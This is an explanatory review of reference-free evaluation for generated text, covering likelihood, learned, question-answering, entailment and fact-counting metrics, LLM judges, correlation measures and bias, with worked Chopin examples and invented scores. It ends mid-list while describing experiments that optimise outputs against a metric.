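# Reference-free evaluation of generated text: its known biases, and what to conclude when metrics, language-model judges and human raters disagree

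## What reference-free evaluation is and how its scores are checked

Reference-free evaluation scores machine-generated text without comparing it to a reference, which is a model answer that a person wrote or approved for the same input. A reference-free metric takes the input (such as a document to summarise, a sentence to translate or a table of facts) and the system's output. A reference-based metric also needs a reference. Both stand in for human ratings, which most researchers still treat as the standard but which are slow and expensive to collect.

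### Why references are useful and often missing

For about two decades, the usual automatic check was similarity to a reference. BLEU, introduced in 2002 for machine translation, counts how many of the output's short word sequences also occur in the reference. BERTScore, from 2020, compares words using numerical vectors computed by a language model, so a synonym can also raise the score. If a competent person wrote the reference, an output close to it is probably good, and anyone can repeat the calculation at almost no cost.

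The weakness of reference-based evaluation is that most inputs have many good answers, while most datasets hold only one. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Text Generation*, a review of 257 papers, point out that a valid rewording gets a low score because it shares few words with the single reference. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, had people check the answers of several question-answering systems and compared the verdicts with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the reference. Of 1,455 distinct answers, 815 (56%) were correct but scored below 0.5. One correctly defined onomatopoeia but scored 0.23 because the reference used other words. A faulty reference can also give wrong answers high scores. For a question about when in pregnancy one can feel a fetus move, the dataset's reference was incorrectly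 "37 to 41 weeks", and two systems that gave the same answer scored 1.0.

Evaluators often have no reference texts. Writing them is expensive, and Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, add that open-ended tasks such as dialogue would need several for each input. Established benchmarks may also be in the training data of the models being tested, as *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) notes, so some researchers collect new inputs, which rarely come with references. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, used one such collection of public data, including weather forecasts, ice-hockey games and phone specifications. It had no reference texts, so they could not use BLEU or ROUGE.

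A program that drafts ten replies and sends the best one has to score text for which nobody has written a reference, and so does a training procedure that rewards a model for good outputs. Ito and colleagues list both among the uses of reference-free metrics. They also warn that these metrics still have costs, because many of them need human ratings as training data. The studies they cite report mixed results on accuracy, with reference-free metrics doing comparatively well where references are few or poor.

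### Data-to-text generation

Data-to-text generation is the task of writing text that states the content of structured data, such as a table or a set of facts. Researchers often write each fact as a triple of subject, property and value. Suppose the input consists of (Chopin, birthplace, Poland) and (Chopin, birth year, 1810), and three systems produce these outputs:

| Output | Content |
|---|---|
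| Chopin was born in Poland in 1810. | Correct |
| Chopin was born in Poland. | Omits the birth year |
| The composer Chopin was born in Poland in 1810. | Adds a profession |

The word "composer" counts as an error even though Chopin was one, because the output is judged against the input, which doesn't mention his profession. *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation* (Sedoc, Mille and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition whose organisers deliberately altered some of the inputs. One altered triple gives Lady Gaga the birth year 1961, which is Barack Obama's. A system should therefore write that Lady Gaga was born in 1961, and correcting the year counts as an error.

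Raters in that competition scored every output on four qualities. No-Omissions means that the text contains all the information in the input, and No-Additions means that it contains nothing else. Sedoc and colleagues group these two under semantic accuracy. The other two, grammaticality and fluency, make up intrinsic quality, which a rater can judge from the text alone. The three Chopin sentences are equally grammatical and fluent, so a rater who never looks at the triples can't tell which one is correct. Other evaluations divide quality differently. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) describes WebNLG+, a widely used set of triples, outputs and ratings in which people scored text structure, relevance, fluency, correctness and data coverage.

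The task suits reference-free scoring unusually well because the input already contains everything the output ought to state. Its references, however, can make scores misleading. *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (2019) examines WikiBio, a dataset that pairs tables of biographical facts with Wikipedia sentences that frequently do not match them. The researchers trained a program to rebuild the tables from the text, and it recovered only about 31% of the entries, partly because the sentences did not contain them. If the reference for the two Chopin triples were "The composer Chopin was born in 1810," the output with the unsupported profession would score higher on word overlap than the correct one.

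### Metrics, judges and people

Most current evaluations use some mix of automatic metrics, LLM judges and human raters. An automatic metric is a fixed formula or a trained model that returns a number. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted with a description of the task and the quality to be rated. *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025) uses typical prompts. In one, the judge must check whether the text omits any input triple and answer 1 if it does or 0 if it doesn't. Separate prompts cover additions, grammaticality and fluency. Human raters usually mark a point on a numbered scale or choose the better of two texts.

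In the GEM competition, people and four language models rated generated text using the same instructions and without a reference. The models' 184,308 ratings cost less than $60 in platform fees, with one model running on local hardware. People supplied about 90,000 ratings at an expected wage of roughly $15 an hour.

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 conference papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. About 95% used automatic metrics. LLM judges appeared in under 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, while human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked a judge against human ratings.

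A language-model judge that receives only the input and the output is a reference-free metric, and Ito and colleagues classify it as one. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) reviews judges that do receive a reference. So when a paper reports that "the metric" and "the judge" disagree, it is often comparing two reference-free methods. The judge's score may well be the better one, but that needs separate evidence, and a written explanation attached to the score is not such evidence.

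It also matters whether the two methods scored the same quality. If they didn't, they can disagree and both be right. For example, a metric for omissions should give "Chopin was born in Poland" a low score, while a judge of fluency should give it a high one. Yang and colleagues examined 183 mentions of automatic metrics from 50 papers and found that only 21–36% of the mentions stated what the metric was meant to measure.

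### Measuring agreement with people

To check a metric, researchers collect human ratings for the outputs of several systems, run the metric on the same outputs and measure how well the two sets of scores agree. The most common measure is Pearson's correlation, r, which is the covariance of the two sets divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is 1 when the paired scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation and −1 when they lie exactly on a falling line. Spearman's correlation, ρ, is Pearson's correlation calculated on ranks instead of scores, so only the order counts. Adding two points to every metric score changes neither correlation, so a judge can give much higher scores than people do and still correlate perfectly with them.

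Pairwise accuracy is easier to interpret. *GEMBA-MQM* (2023) defines it as the number of system pairs that the metric puts in the same order as people do, divided by the total number of pairs. Ten systems make 45 pairs, so a metric that gets 36 of them right has an accuracy of 0.8; random guessing would give about 0.5. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, favour this measure because people mostly use metrics to choose between two systems. Its drawback is that a tiny difference between two systems counts as much as a large one. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, therefore proposed a "soft" version that accounts for how statistically certain each ordering is. The 2024 metrics competition of WMT, the main machine-translation conference, adopted it for comparing systems.

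All these numbers depend heavily on whether they measure agreement on single outputs (instance-level agreement) or on whole systems, after averaging each system's scores (system-level agreement). The invented scores below, on a scale from 1 to 10, show how much the two can differ. Each cell gives the human score first and the metric's score second.

| System | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Mean |
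|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 / 8 | 8 / 4 | 4 / 8 | 4 / 4 | 6 / 6 |
| B | 7 / 7 | 3 / 7 | 7 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 5 / 5 |
| C | 6 / 6 | 2 / 6 | 2 / 2 | 6 / 2 | 4 / 4 |

The means are identical, so the system-level correlation and pairwise accuracy are both 1. But the metric is four points off on half of the outputs, and the correlation over all twelve is only 0.14.

*Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways to compute an instance-level correlation. The first pools all the outputs, which gives the 0.14 above. The second correlates metric and human scores across systems for each input and averages the results, which gives −0.12 for the same table. The third correlates them across inputs for each system and averages those results, which gives exactly 0. The paper combines these three methods and system-level correlation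 with three correlation coefficients, and compares the resulting twelve measures on 32 metrics and six datasets. The choice of measure changed which metrics ranked highest. A report that a metric "correlates at 0.6 with human judgement" is therefore hard to use unless it also gives the level and the coefficient.

Real metrics show the same gap as the table. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that, for translation into English, BLEU's correlation with human judgments was above 0.9 for systems but below 0.5 for single segments. Chaganty and colleagues found that ROUGE-L correlated well with human judgments across question-answering systems, but at only 0.31 on the answers of one of them. Such metrics may be acceptable for ranking systems, but they are a poor basis for picking the best of ten candidate replies, because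 that choice depends entirely on the scores of single outputs.

High system-level agreement also deserves some suspicion, because it is calculated from only one point per system, often a dozen or so in total. One very bad system that every rater puts last can raise Pearson's r by itself. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) looked only at pairs of summarisation systems with close automatic scores, as is usual when a researcher claims an improvement. For those pairs, their best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human ratings was near 0.

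### Random error and bias

The metric in the toy table makes large errors that happen to cancel. On system A it is four points too low once and four points too high once, so the mean is correct. Random errors also tend to cancel in the long run because they go in either direction, so averaging over more outputs reduces the error in the mean. Chaganty and colleagues give the variance of an average of n independent human ratings as (σ_f² + σ_a²)/n, where σ_f² is the real variation in quality between outputs and σ_a² is the inconsistency of the raters, so a hundred times as many ratings make the typical error ten times smaller.

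Bias is an error that recurs for one type of text or system. Suppose the metric gave every output of system C an extra 1.5 points, perhaps because C writes longer sentences. C's mean would rise from 4 to 5.5 and overtake B's mean of 5, though people prefer B. Using four thousand inputs instead of four would not reduce the error, and would make the wrong ranking look more certain.

In *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, Wei and Jia (2021) measured how much of metrics' error comes from bias. They used human ratings of 17 summarisation systems, which make 136 pairs, and simulated repeated evaluations by resampling the data. SUPERT, an early reference-free metric, ordered 39.0% of the pairs differently from people, and bias accounted for 38.2 percentage points of that. The reference-based ROUGE did better, at 29.6%, but nearly all of its error was also bias,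 so scoring more summaries would have helped neither metric much.

Wei and Jia define a system's true quality as the average of infinitely many human ratings, so human ratings have no bias in this analysis. If people as a group overrate some kind of text, the definition counts their error as correct. The analysis does include the random error in human ratings, which can be large when there are few of them. In the 2020 round of the WMT metrics competition, the first human evaluation of two translation systems contradicted most of the metrics, but a second, manual evaluation agreed with the metrics. Wei and Jia found that a metric with a small, steady bias can beat a small panel of people at telling which of two translation systems is better, especially when the systems are close in quality.

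## How the main reference-free metrics compute a score

Some reference-free metrics score an output by the probability that another generation model assigns to it. Others predict the score a person would give, or check the output's facts against the input. This choice largely determines which errors recur, and averaging can't remove recurring errors. The examples below illustrate this with the two Chopin triples, (Chopin, birthplace, Poland) and (Chopin, birth year, 1810). All scores for the Chopin sentences are invented, except those that follow from counting facts.

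### Likelihood

A language model writes one word at a time (strictly, one token, which may be only part of a word). At each step it gives every possible next word a probability, based on the input and the words so far. A likelihood metric runs the same calculation on a text that some other system wrote. If x is the input and y₁, y₂, … are the output's N words, the score is the average log-probability:

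score(x, y) = (1/N) × Σ log P(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, x)

The best possible score is 0. Dividing by N keeps long texts from scoring lower merely because they are long. Prism-src applies this formula to translation, using a model trained on many language pairs, as Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) explain in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative of the same average, so lower is better. Evaluators often compute perplexity from the output alone. It then measures fluency, and "Chopin was born in France in 1810" may score as well as the correct sentence.

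Prism-src scores only translations, but its formula works equally well with a model that turns triples into text. The table gives an invented probability for each word, followed by one for ending the sentence.

| Output | Probabilities | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Chopin was born in Poland in 1810. | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 | −0.17 |
| Chopin was born in Poland. | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 | −0.33 |
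| The composer Chopin was born in Poland in 1810. | 0.05, 0.4, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 | −0.52 |
| Poland is where Chopin was born, in 1810. | 0.04, 0.1, 0.3, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 | −0.90 |

The missing year lowers the score only slightly, because it affects just the probability of stopping after "Poland". The fourth sentence is correct but ranks last because this model rarely begins a sentence with "Poland", and the formula lowers the score for an unusual word just as it does for a wrong one.

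In a real example from Deutsch and colleagues, a man in the German source sentence isn't ill but has a bad hangover. The word for hangover, *Kater*, also means "tomcat". Prism-src gave the human translation a score of −1.6 and gave a much better score, −0.4, to a translation in which the man has "only one powerful cat".

GPTScore extends the method to general-purpose language models by adding an instruction to the input, so the score is the likelihood of the output given the task description and the data. In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) applied it to text generated from triples, using probabilities from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Their results were inconclusive, and they did not investigate why.

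### Learned regression

One way to make a metric agree with people is to train it directly on their scores. COMET-QE does this for translation. A multilingual encoder converts the source sentence and the translation into vectors, and the metric combines these into one representation and computes a score from it. Training adjusts the whole network until that score is close to the human score. The original COMET has the same design but also encodes a reference.

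In *Are References Really Needed?* (2021), Rei, Farinha and colleagues trained their models in two stages. They first used direct assessments, in which a rater gives each translation an overall score, and then scores from MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), in which annotators mark individual errors. They standardised the MQM scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. An earlier entry by the same group, *Unbabel’s Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020), also included a model trained on rankings of translations instead of scores.

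This approach suits translation because the WMT competition collects new human ratings every year, while most other tasks have far fewer ratings. Ito and colleagues describe two substitutes for human scores as training data. Developers can run a reference-based metric on old outputs and train the new metric to predict its scores, or they can label references "good" and damaged copies of them "bad". Both kinds of metric run without a reference, but they may learn the faults of whatever produced their labels. For example, a model that predicts BLEU perfectly would give low scores to valid rewordings, as BLEU does.

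Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, found that human raters tended to give accurate texts lower scores for semantic accuracy when the grammar or organisation was poor. A regression model trained on such ratings would probably do the same, and its single score would not reveal the error. *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (2025) notes that learned metrics also generalise poorly to domains and criteria outside their training data.

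### Question answering

A text that states a fact should let a reader answer a question about it. QuestEval, a metric for summaries, automates this test in both directions. One model writes questions with known answers from the source document, and another tries to answer them from the summary alone. The metric then repeats the process with questions from the summary and answers from the document. Wrong or missing answers in the first direction point to omissions, and in the second to unsupported content. The score for each direction is the average similarity between the known answers a and the answers found in the other text, a′:

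score = (1/number of questions) × Σ similarity(a, a′)

A good summary leaves out minor details, so QuestEval can also weight the document's questions by importance. Deutsch and colleagues explain that the weights come from a model trained to predict whether the reference summaries in CNN/DailyMail, a dataset of news articles, would answer a given question. References therefore influence the score even though the metric doesn't use any when it runs.

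QuestEval's models learned from SQuAD, a set of questions about passages of text, and can't read tables or triples. Few datasets contain questions about structured data, and writing a new one for every task would be expensive. Rebuffel, Scialom and colleagues (2021), in *Data-QuestEval*, found a way to produce the training examples automatically:

1. Train a question generator on SQuAD.
2. Take a data-to-text dataset, where each structured input has a written description, and generate questions from the descriptions. "Chopin was born in Poland in 1810" might yield "Where was Chopin born?" with the answer "Poland".
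3. Replace each description with its structured input. The result is a synthetic example made up of triples, a question and an answer.
4. Use these examples to train one model that answers questions from triples and another that writes questions from triples.

Data-QuestEval also replaces QuestEval's word-overlap comparison of answers with BERTScore, which can give credit for related words. Word overlap fails when a table has "Place of birth: France" and the text has "She is a French…".

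Step 3 only works if the description and the data state the same facts. WikiBio's sentences often contain facts missing from its tables, so some synthetic questions must have answers that aren't in the model's input, and training on them may teach the model to guess.

For the two faulty Chopin sentences, the calculation could go as follows.

| Direction | "Chopin was born in Poland." | "The composer Chopin was born in Poland in 1810." |
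|---|---|---|
| Questions from the triples, answers from the output | Where born? 1. When born? 0. Average 0.5 | Where born? 1. When born? 1. Average 1 |
| Questions from the output, answers from the triples | Where born? 1. Average 1 | Where born? 1. When born? 1. What profession? 0. Average 0.67 |

The metric detects "composer" only if the generator produces a question about Chopin's profession. If the questions cover only where and when Chopin was born, the faulty sentence gets a perfect score in both directions. The answering model can also fail, for example by producing "composer" based on its training when the triples contain no answer. An evaluator can look for such failures by reading the questions and answers. In one of Rebuffel and colleagues' examples, a garbled output mentioned a "james patson", a name that occurs nowhere in the triples. The generator produced a question about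 where James Patson died, which scored 0 because the triples contained no answer.

The method is also slow because it has to generate text before it can compute a score. Soto Martinez, Parmentier and Gardent (2025), in *Semantic Evaluation of Multilingual Knowledge Graph-to-Text Generation via NLI Fine-Tuning*, add that some questions and answers may be unrelated to the input.

### Entailment

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). An output is semantically accurate if it entails the input's facts and they entail it. Dušek and Kasner built a metric on this idea with no further training, using a RoBERTa model that others had fine-tuned on a general collection of sentence pairs.

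The method first turns each triple into a sentence with a template. Some templates are specific to a property, and a general one covers the rest: "The [property] of [subject] is [value]." The Chopin triples become "The birthplace of Chopin is Poland" and "The birth year of Chopin is 1810." Two checks follow:

- For omissions, the output is the premise and each fact in turn is the hypothesis. Any fact that fails is missing from the output.
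- For additions, all the facts together are the premise and the whole output is the hypothesis. If this check fails, the output contains something that the facts don't support.

A check passes when entailment is the most probable of the three labels. The verdict is "OK", "omission", "addition" or both errors, and the lowest entailment probability from all the checks is the confidence score. In Dušek and Kasner's example, the input describes Blue Spice as a pub in the riverside area, and the output reads "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The check for the location passes with an entailment probability of 0.97. The check for the pub fails with 0.04 and the check for additions fails with 0.11, so the metric correctly reports both errors.

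For "Chopin was born in Poland," the model might score entailment at 0.98 for the birthplace and 0.03 for the birth year. The metric would then report an omission and identify the missing fact. The sentence would pass the check for additions, because the facts entail it. The metric may miss the addition in "The composer Chopin was born in Poland in 1810." This sentence includes both facts but should fail the check for additions, because neither fact gives his profession. However, the check scores the whole sentence at once, and the facts support nearly all of it. If the model assigns 0.55 to entailment and 0.43 to neutral, the sentence passes. Even when a sentence fails, the check can't show which word caused the failure.

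Templates cause other mistakes. Dušek and Kasner extracted one for nationality that joins the subject and value with "was", which works for "French" but produces nonsense for "United States". The model also treated some reasonable wordings as errors, such as "cheap" for a price range below £20. The metric is generally weaker on varied language. On restaurant descriptions labelled by experts, it correctly separated accurate from inaccurate texts in 98% of cases for one system's texts, but in only 70% for texts written by people. Ignoring a single noisy value in the data raised the lower figure to 76.5%.

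Researchers still use the method. *SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec et al., 2025) used it alongside newer entailment metrics and LLM judges to measure whether its training procedure made models more faithful to the input.

### Fact classifiers and fact counts

General entailment models are not trained on triples, so Zhang, Balalau and Manolescu (2023), in *FactSpotter*, trained a small language model to decide whether a text correctly expresses a given triple. They took positive examples from existing data-to-text datasets and created negative ones by altering either the triple or the text. For the text "The Myth of Sisyphus was written by Albert Camus", an altered triple might name Simone de Beauvoir as the author, while an altered text might stop at "was written". A mix of 90% altered triples and 10% altered texts worked best.

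FactSpotter's score is the average probability over all the triples in the input:

score = (1/number of triples) × Σ P(the text expresses the triple)

If the classifier gives the birthplace a probability of 0.99 and the year 0.02, "Chopin was born in Poland" would score about 0.5. The composer sentence expresses both triples, so it would score 0.99, the same as the correct sentence. The calculation does not check what else the text contains, so FactSpotter cannot detect additions. On test data from five datasets, the classifier judged single triples correctly 95–99% of the time, but that figure does not cover unsupported content.

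Soto Martinez and colleagues cover both kinds of error by predicting two numbers. Precision is the share of the text's facts that are in the input, and recall is the share of the input's facts that are in the text. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Output | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chopin was born in Poland in 1810. | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1 |
| Chopin was born in Poland. | 1/1 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
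| The composer Chopin was born in Poland in 1810. | 2/3 | 2/2 | 0.80 |

A perfect metric would return these values. F1 scores the addition higher than the omission, but only because of the counts in this two-triple example. An evaluator who considers invented facts worse than missing ones should look at precision and recall separately.

Training such a metric requires texts with known precision and recall, but counting the facts in free text is laborious. Soto Martinez and colleagues avoided this by using WebNLG, where each text matches its set of triples, so the number of triples gives the number of facts. They kept each text but paired it with a different set of triples. Precision is then the number of triples the two sets share divided by the size of the original set, and recall is the same number divided by the size of the new set. For example, "Alice is an American writer" matches two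 triples, one for occupation and one for country. Paired with the occupation triple alone, the text has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.

They machine-translated the English texts into Irish, Maltese, Russian, Welsh and Xhosa and filtered out poor translations, which gave 1.77 million examples in six languages. They then fine-tuned a multilingual entailment model on these examples to predict a number instead of the three labels. The number is precision when the triples are the premise and the text is the hypothesis, and recall when the two are swapped.

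The gain is largest outside English. One test used each metric to match sets of triples to their texts among 100 candidates per language. For Russian, the three versions of the new metric matched 93–99% correctly, compared with 11% for FactSpotter and 5% for Data-QuestEval, both trained only on English. The weak point is the training data, because some bad translations probably survived the filter, and errors made by swapping triples may differ from those that real systems make. The metric also returns only totals, so a precision of 0.67 doesn't show that "composer" is the problem.

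Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026), in *XQDT*, fine-tuned language models to produce the details first. XQDT labels every triple in the input as correct, incorrect or omitted, and writes a new triple for each extra fact in the text. It then computes the scores from the labels:

precision = correct / (correct + incorrect + extra)

recall = correct / (correct + incorrect + omitted)

In one example, a text about Marie Curie gets three of five facts right, gives the wrong birthplace, omits the year of death and adds two other facts. It therefore states six facts in total, so precision is 3/6 and recall is 3/5.

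Extra facts were the hardest to find. On synthetic errors made from WebNLG, the best fine-tuned versions reached an F1 of about 97% for incorrect and omitted triples but 82% for extra ones. GPT-5.1, prompted without fine-tuning, reached 78% for incorrect triples, 82% for omitted ones and 18% for extra ones. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the task, because a model can copy an omitted triple from the input but has to find an extra fact in the text and put it into triple form. The 18% probably understates how well GPT-5.1 detected extra facts, because this test counted an answer only if subject, property and value all matched the answer key exactly. An answer with "occupation" where the key had "profession" would get no credit.

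### LLM judges: ratings, questions and choices

An LLM judge can be given a new task by changing its prompt, without any training. Some developers fine-tune smaller models as judges to save money, but these judges use the same formats.

The simplest format is a rating scale, such as semantic accuracy from 1 to 5. A judge might give the omission a 3 and the composer sentence a 5, perhaps because it has learned from other texts that Chopin was a composer. The prompt can include an instruction to use only the triples, but the score alone doesn't show whether the judge followed it.

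BinEval, a 2026 method, splits the judgement into yes/no questions, which a language model normally writes. Priyanka and colleagues supplied their own. For faithfulness, they used three questions to check whether the text avoided unsupported facts, wrong names or values, and wrong relations, and the score was the share that the text passed. For coverage, they asked of each triple whether the text expressed it. If the input had two triples and the text, "Chopin was born in Poland", expressed only one, its coverage score would be 0.5.

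To see what these scores measure, Priyanka and colleagues manually checked the outputs of two systems for the same 110 inputs. The systems were T5-large, an older model fine-tuned for the task, and Nemotron-3-Ultra, a recent model that they only prompted. Two LLM judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, scored the same outputs.

| Type of error | Found by people | Found by DeepSeek | Found by GLM |
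|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with an omission | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Contradictions and corrupted names or values | 10 | 10 | 8 |

However, the judges flagged only one of the twelve outputs in which people found unsupported additions, meaning plausible content that the triples didn't state. One of the three questions had asked the judges about exactly this. These numbers are small, and they may make the judges look better than they are, since one author did the annotation and another settled the disputed cases while able to see the judges' explanations. Because any such bias would favor the judges, their failure on additions is more convincing. It also fits the GPT-5.1 result above.

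*AutoChecklist* (2026), which presents a tool for building lists of yes/no questions, argues that yes/no answers avoid both the subjectivity of rating scales and the effect of presentation order in pairwise choices. Checklist methods differ in how they get their questions and weight the answers. According to *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (2025), CheckEval splits broad criteria into questions, TICK derives questions from the instructions the system received, and RocketEval gives the answers different weights.

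It is doubtful that the extra questions make a judge more accurate. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) reports that they don't always help. *SESSE* (2026) describes a method that derives its questions from a judge's own past errors. With capable judges, the method did not differ significantly in accuracy from a single overall judgement with step-by-step reasoning, and one configuration needed about 282 model calls per example. The better argument for the questions is that a developer can learn what to fix from a "no" on the birth year, but not from a rating of 3.

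In pairwise choice, the judge compares two outputs for the same input and picks the better one. This removes the need for a scale, but the result is only relative. If the judge has to choose between the two faulty Chopin sentences, its answer won't show that both are wrong. The evaluator can allow ties, but this helps only when the outputs are about equally bad.

The prompt may also have the judge write a comparison text. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reprints the instructions of Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark for chat models, which tell the judge to write its own answer first and then compare both candidates with it. The judge's answer serves as a pseudo-reference, a machine-written substitute for a human reference. If it contains a mistake, the judge may prefer a candidate with the same mistake.

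### Span annotation

In span annotation, the judge marks each continuous stretch of text, or span, that contains an error and labels the error with a category. People have long done this for translation under MQM, and the first models to automate it were fine-tuned for the task. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Span Annotators*, tested whether prompted language models could do it.

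The result is a set of annotations ⟨s, e, c⟩, where s and e are the start and end positions of a span, and c is a category from a fixed list, such as "contradictory" or "not checkable". The prompt contains the text, the categories, detailed guidelines and any input data. For each error, the model returns a short reason, the exact words from the text and the category number. For the composer sentence, a correct answer would mark "composer" as not checkable. An evaluator who needs one number can count the spans, perhaps with a heavier penalty for serious errors.

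The results depended a good deal on the wording of the prompt. Kasner and colleagues measured the overlap between the models' annotations and their own on 84 generated texts, using an F1 score that gives partial credit for partly matching spans. Removing the detailed guidelines lowered Llama 3.3's score from 0.16 to 0.09 and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.23 to 0.19. When they asked Llama 3.3 to reason step by step, it marked 0.8 errors per text instead of 2.4, and its score fell to 0.08. The longer reasoning often ended with a real error left unmarked.

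Annotations can be correct even when they overlap little, because two careful annotators can mark different errors or draw the boundaries of the same error differently. When Kasner and colleagues checked a sample by hand, about half of the models' annotations were completely correct, a share similar to that of crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

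Span annotation cannot mark omissions, because a missing fact has no position in the text. For example, "Chopin was born in Poland" contains no wrong words to mark, even if it leaves out facts from the input. An evaluator who uses span annotation for data-to-text generation therefore needs a separate check for omissions, such as one question per triple.

### What each method uses and can miss

The last column lists errors that follow from how each method works. Any method can also fail because its underlying model makes a mistake.

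| Method | Information it uses | Training data | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity without the input | Output | General text | Any error of fact in a fluent sentence |
| Prism-src | Source and translation | Translations in many languages | Mistranslations that its model finds probable |
| COMET-QE | Source and translation | Human ratings of translations | Errors that raters overlooked or that are rare in the ratings |
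| QuestEval | Document and summary | Questions about text; news summaries for the weights | Errors that no question covers |
| Data-QuestEval | Structured data and output | Questions generated from written descriptions of data | Errors that no question covers |
| Entailment (Dušek and Kasner) | Triples as template sentences, and output | General sentence pairs | Small additions to a mostly supported sentence; poor grammar |
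| FactSpotter | Each triple and the output | Matching and altered pairs of triple and text | All additions |
| Multilingual knowledge-graph metric | Triples and output | Texts with swapped triples, partly machine-translated | Errors unlike the synthetic ones |
| XQDT | Triples and output | Synthetic errors with a label for each triple | Some additions, the hardest type for it to find |
| LLM judge, rating | Input, output and instructions | General training, sometimes human ratings | Plausible additions |
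| LLM judge, yes/no questions | Input, output and questions | As above | Plausible additions; anything that no question covers |
| LLM judge, pairwise choice | Input and two outputs | As above | Errors that both outputs share |
| LLM judge, span annotation | Input, output, categories and guidelines | As above | Omissions |

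## Does a reference-free metric favour its own model? The argument and the experiments

Prism-src is a likelihood metric, so it gives high scores to text that its own translation model would generate. Deutsch and colleagues argue that every reference-free metric has such a bias, even one that contains no text generator. Their experiments support the claim for some metrics, but the general argument proves less than it seems to. Later experiments found a related problem in both reference-free and reference-based metrics, which tend to overrate systems built using the same metric or a similar one.

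### The argument

A text generator combines a scoring function with a search procedure. For an input x, the function θ(x, y) gives each possible output y a number, and the procedure searches for the output with the highest number. Deutsch and colleagues reason from there:

1. A reference-free metric M(x, y) also takes an input and an output and returns a number, so it could serve as a generator's scoring function.
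2. For every input, some output gets the highest possible score from M. Finding it may take an impractical amount of computing, but it exists.
3. A system that always returned this top-scoring output would get the best possible result on M. The "perfect" system for the metric is therefore already known.
4. If another system writes something better than the top-scoring output, M can't give it a higher score. The better text normally loses points for being different.

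The argument doesn't apply to reference-based metrics because they need a reference, which a system doesn't have when it generates text. Deutsch and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't use reference-free metrics to measure progress on a task, since the easiest way to raise the score is to search harder for text the metric already rates highly. They would rather the money went to collecting references.

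They treat fluency and faithfulness to the input separately from other qualities. A reference has no obvious benefit for judging these two, so evaluators have to do without one, and the same limits apply. Semantic accuracy in data-to-text generation belongs in this group. They advise reporting reference-free scores for these qualities as descriptions of a system's behaviour and not treating them as targets.

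### What the argument leaves open

Steps 1 to 3 also apply to people who rate translations without seeing a reference, because they too assign a number to each pair of input and output, and some output would get their highest rating. This is no evidence that they overrate text like their own. The same steps would apply even to a perfect metric, but its top-scoring output would be the best text possible, so no system could write the better text that step 4 requires. The argument shows only that if a metric's top-scoring output is mediocre, the metric underrates some better texts. Experiments are needed to find out whether this is true of a real metric and how often it changes a ranking.

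Reference-based metrics are more like reference-free ones than the argument suggests. BLEU also has a top-scoring output for each input, the reference itself, and it scores a better translation lower. The advantage of a reference is that a person wrote the top-scoring text. How much this helps depends on whether people still write better than the systems being evaluated.

Step 4 also assumes that the metric has one top-scoring output, or a few similar ones, but metrics that count facts can have many. "Chopin was born in Poland in 1810" and "Poland is where Chopin was born, in 1810" both state the two input facts and nothing else, so a perfect fact-counting metric gives both an F1 of 1. A likelihood metric would give the less common wording a lower score, as the invented probabilities in the previous section showed.

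Finally, judging may be easier than writing. Checking whether a sentence gives Chopin's birth year takes much less skill than writing a good biography, and a model may recognise good text that it would rarely produce. In Prism-src, the same model can write translations and score them, so the bias is easy to predict. COMET-QE only predicts human ratings and does not generate translations. Its "own" output is whatever text it scores highest, which need not resemble the output of any actual system.

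### Optimising a metric

Deutsch and colleagues tested how easily a program can find high-scoring outputs. They used three metrics with different search procedures:

- For Prism-src, they ran beam search with the metric's own translation model. Beam search extends a text word by word and keeps several of the most probable versions at each step.
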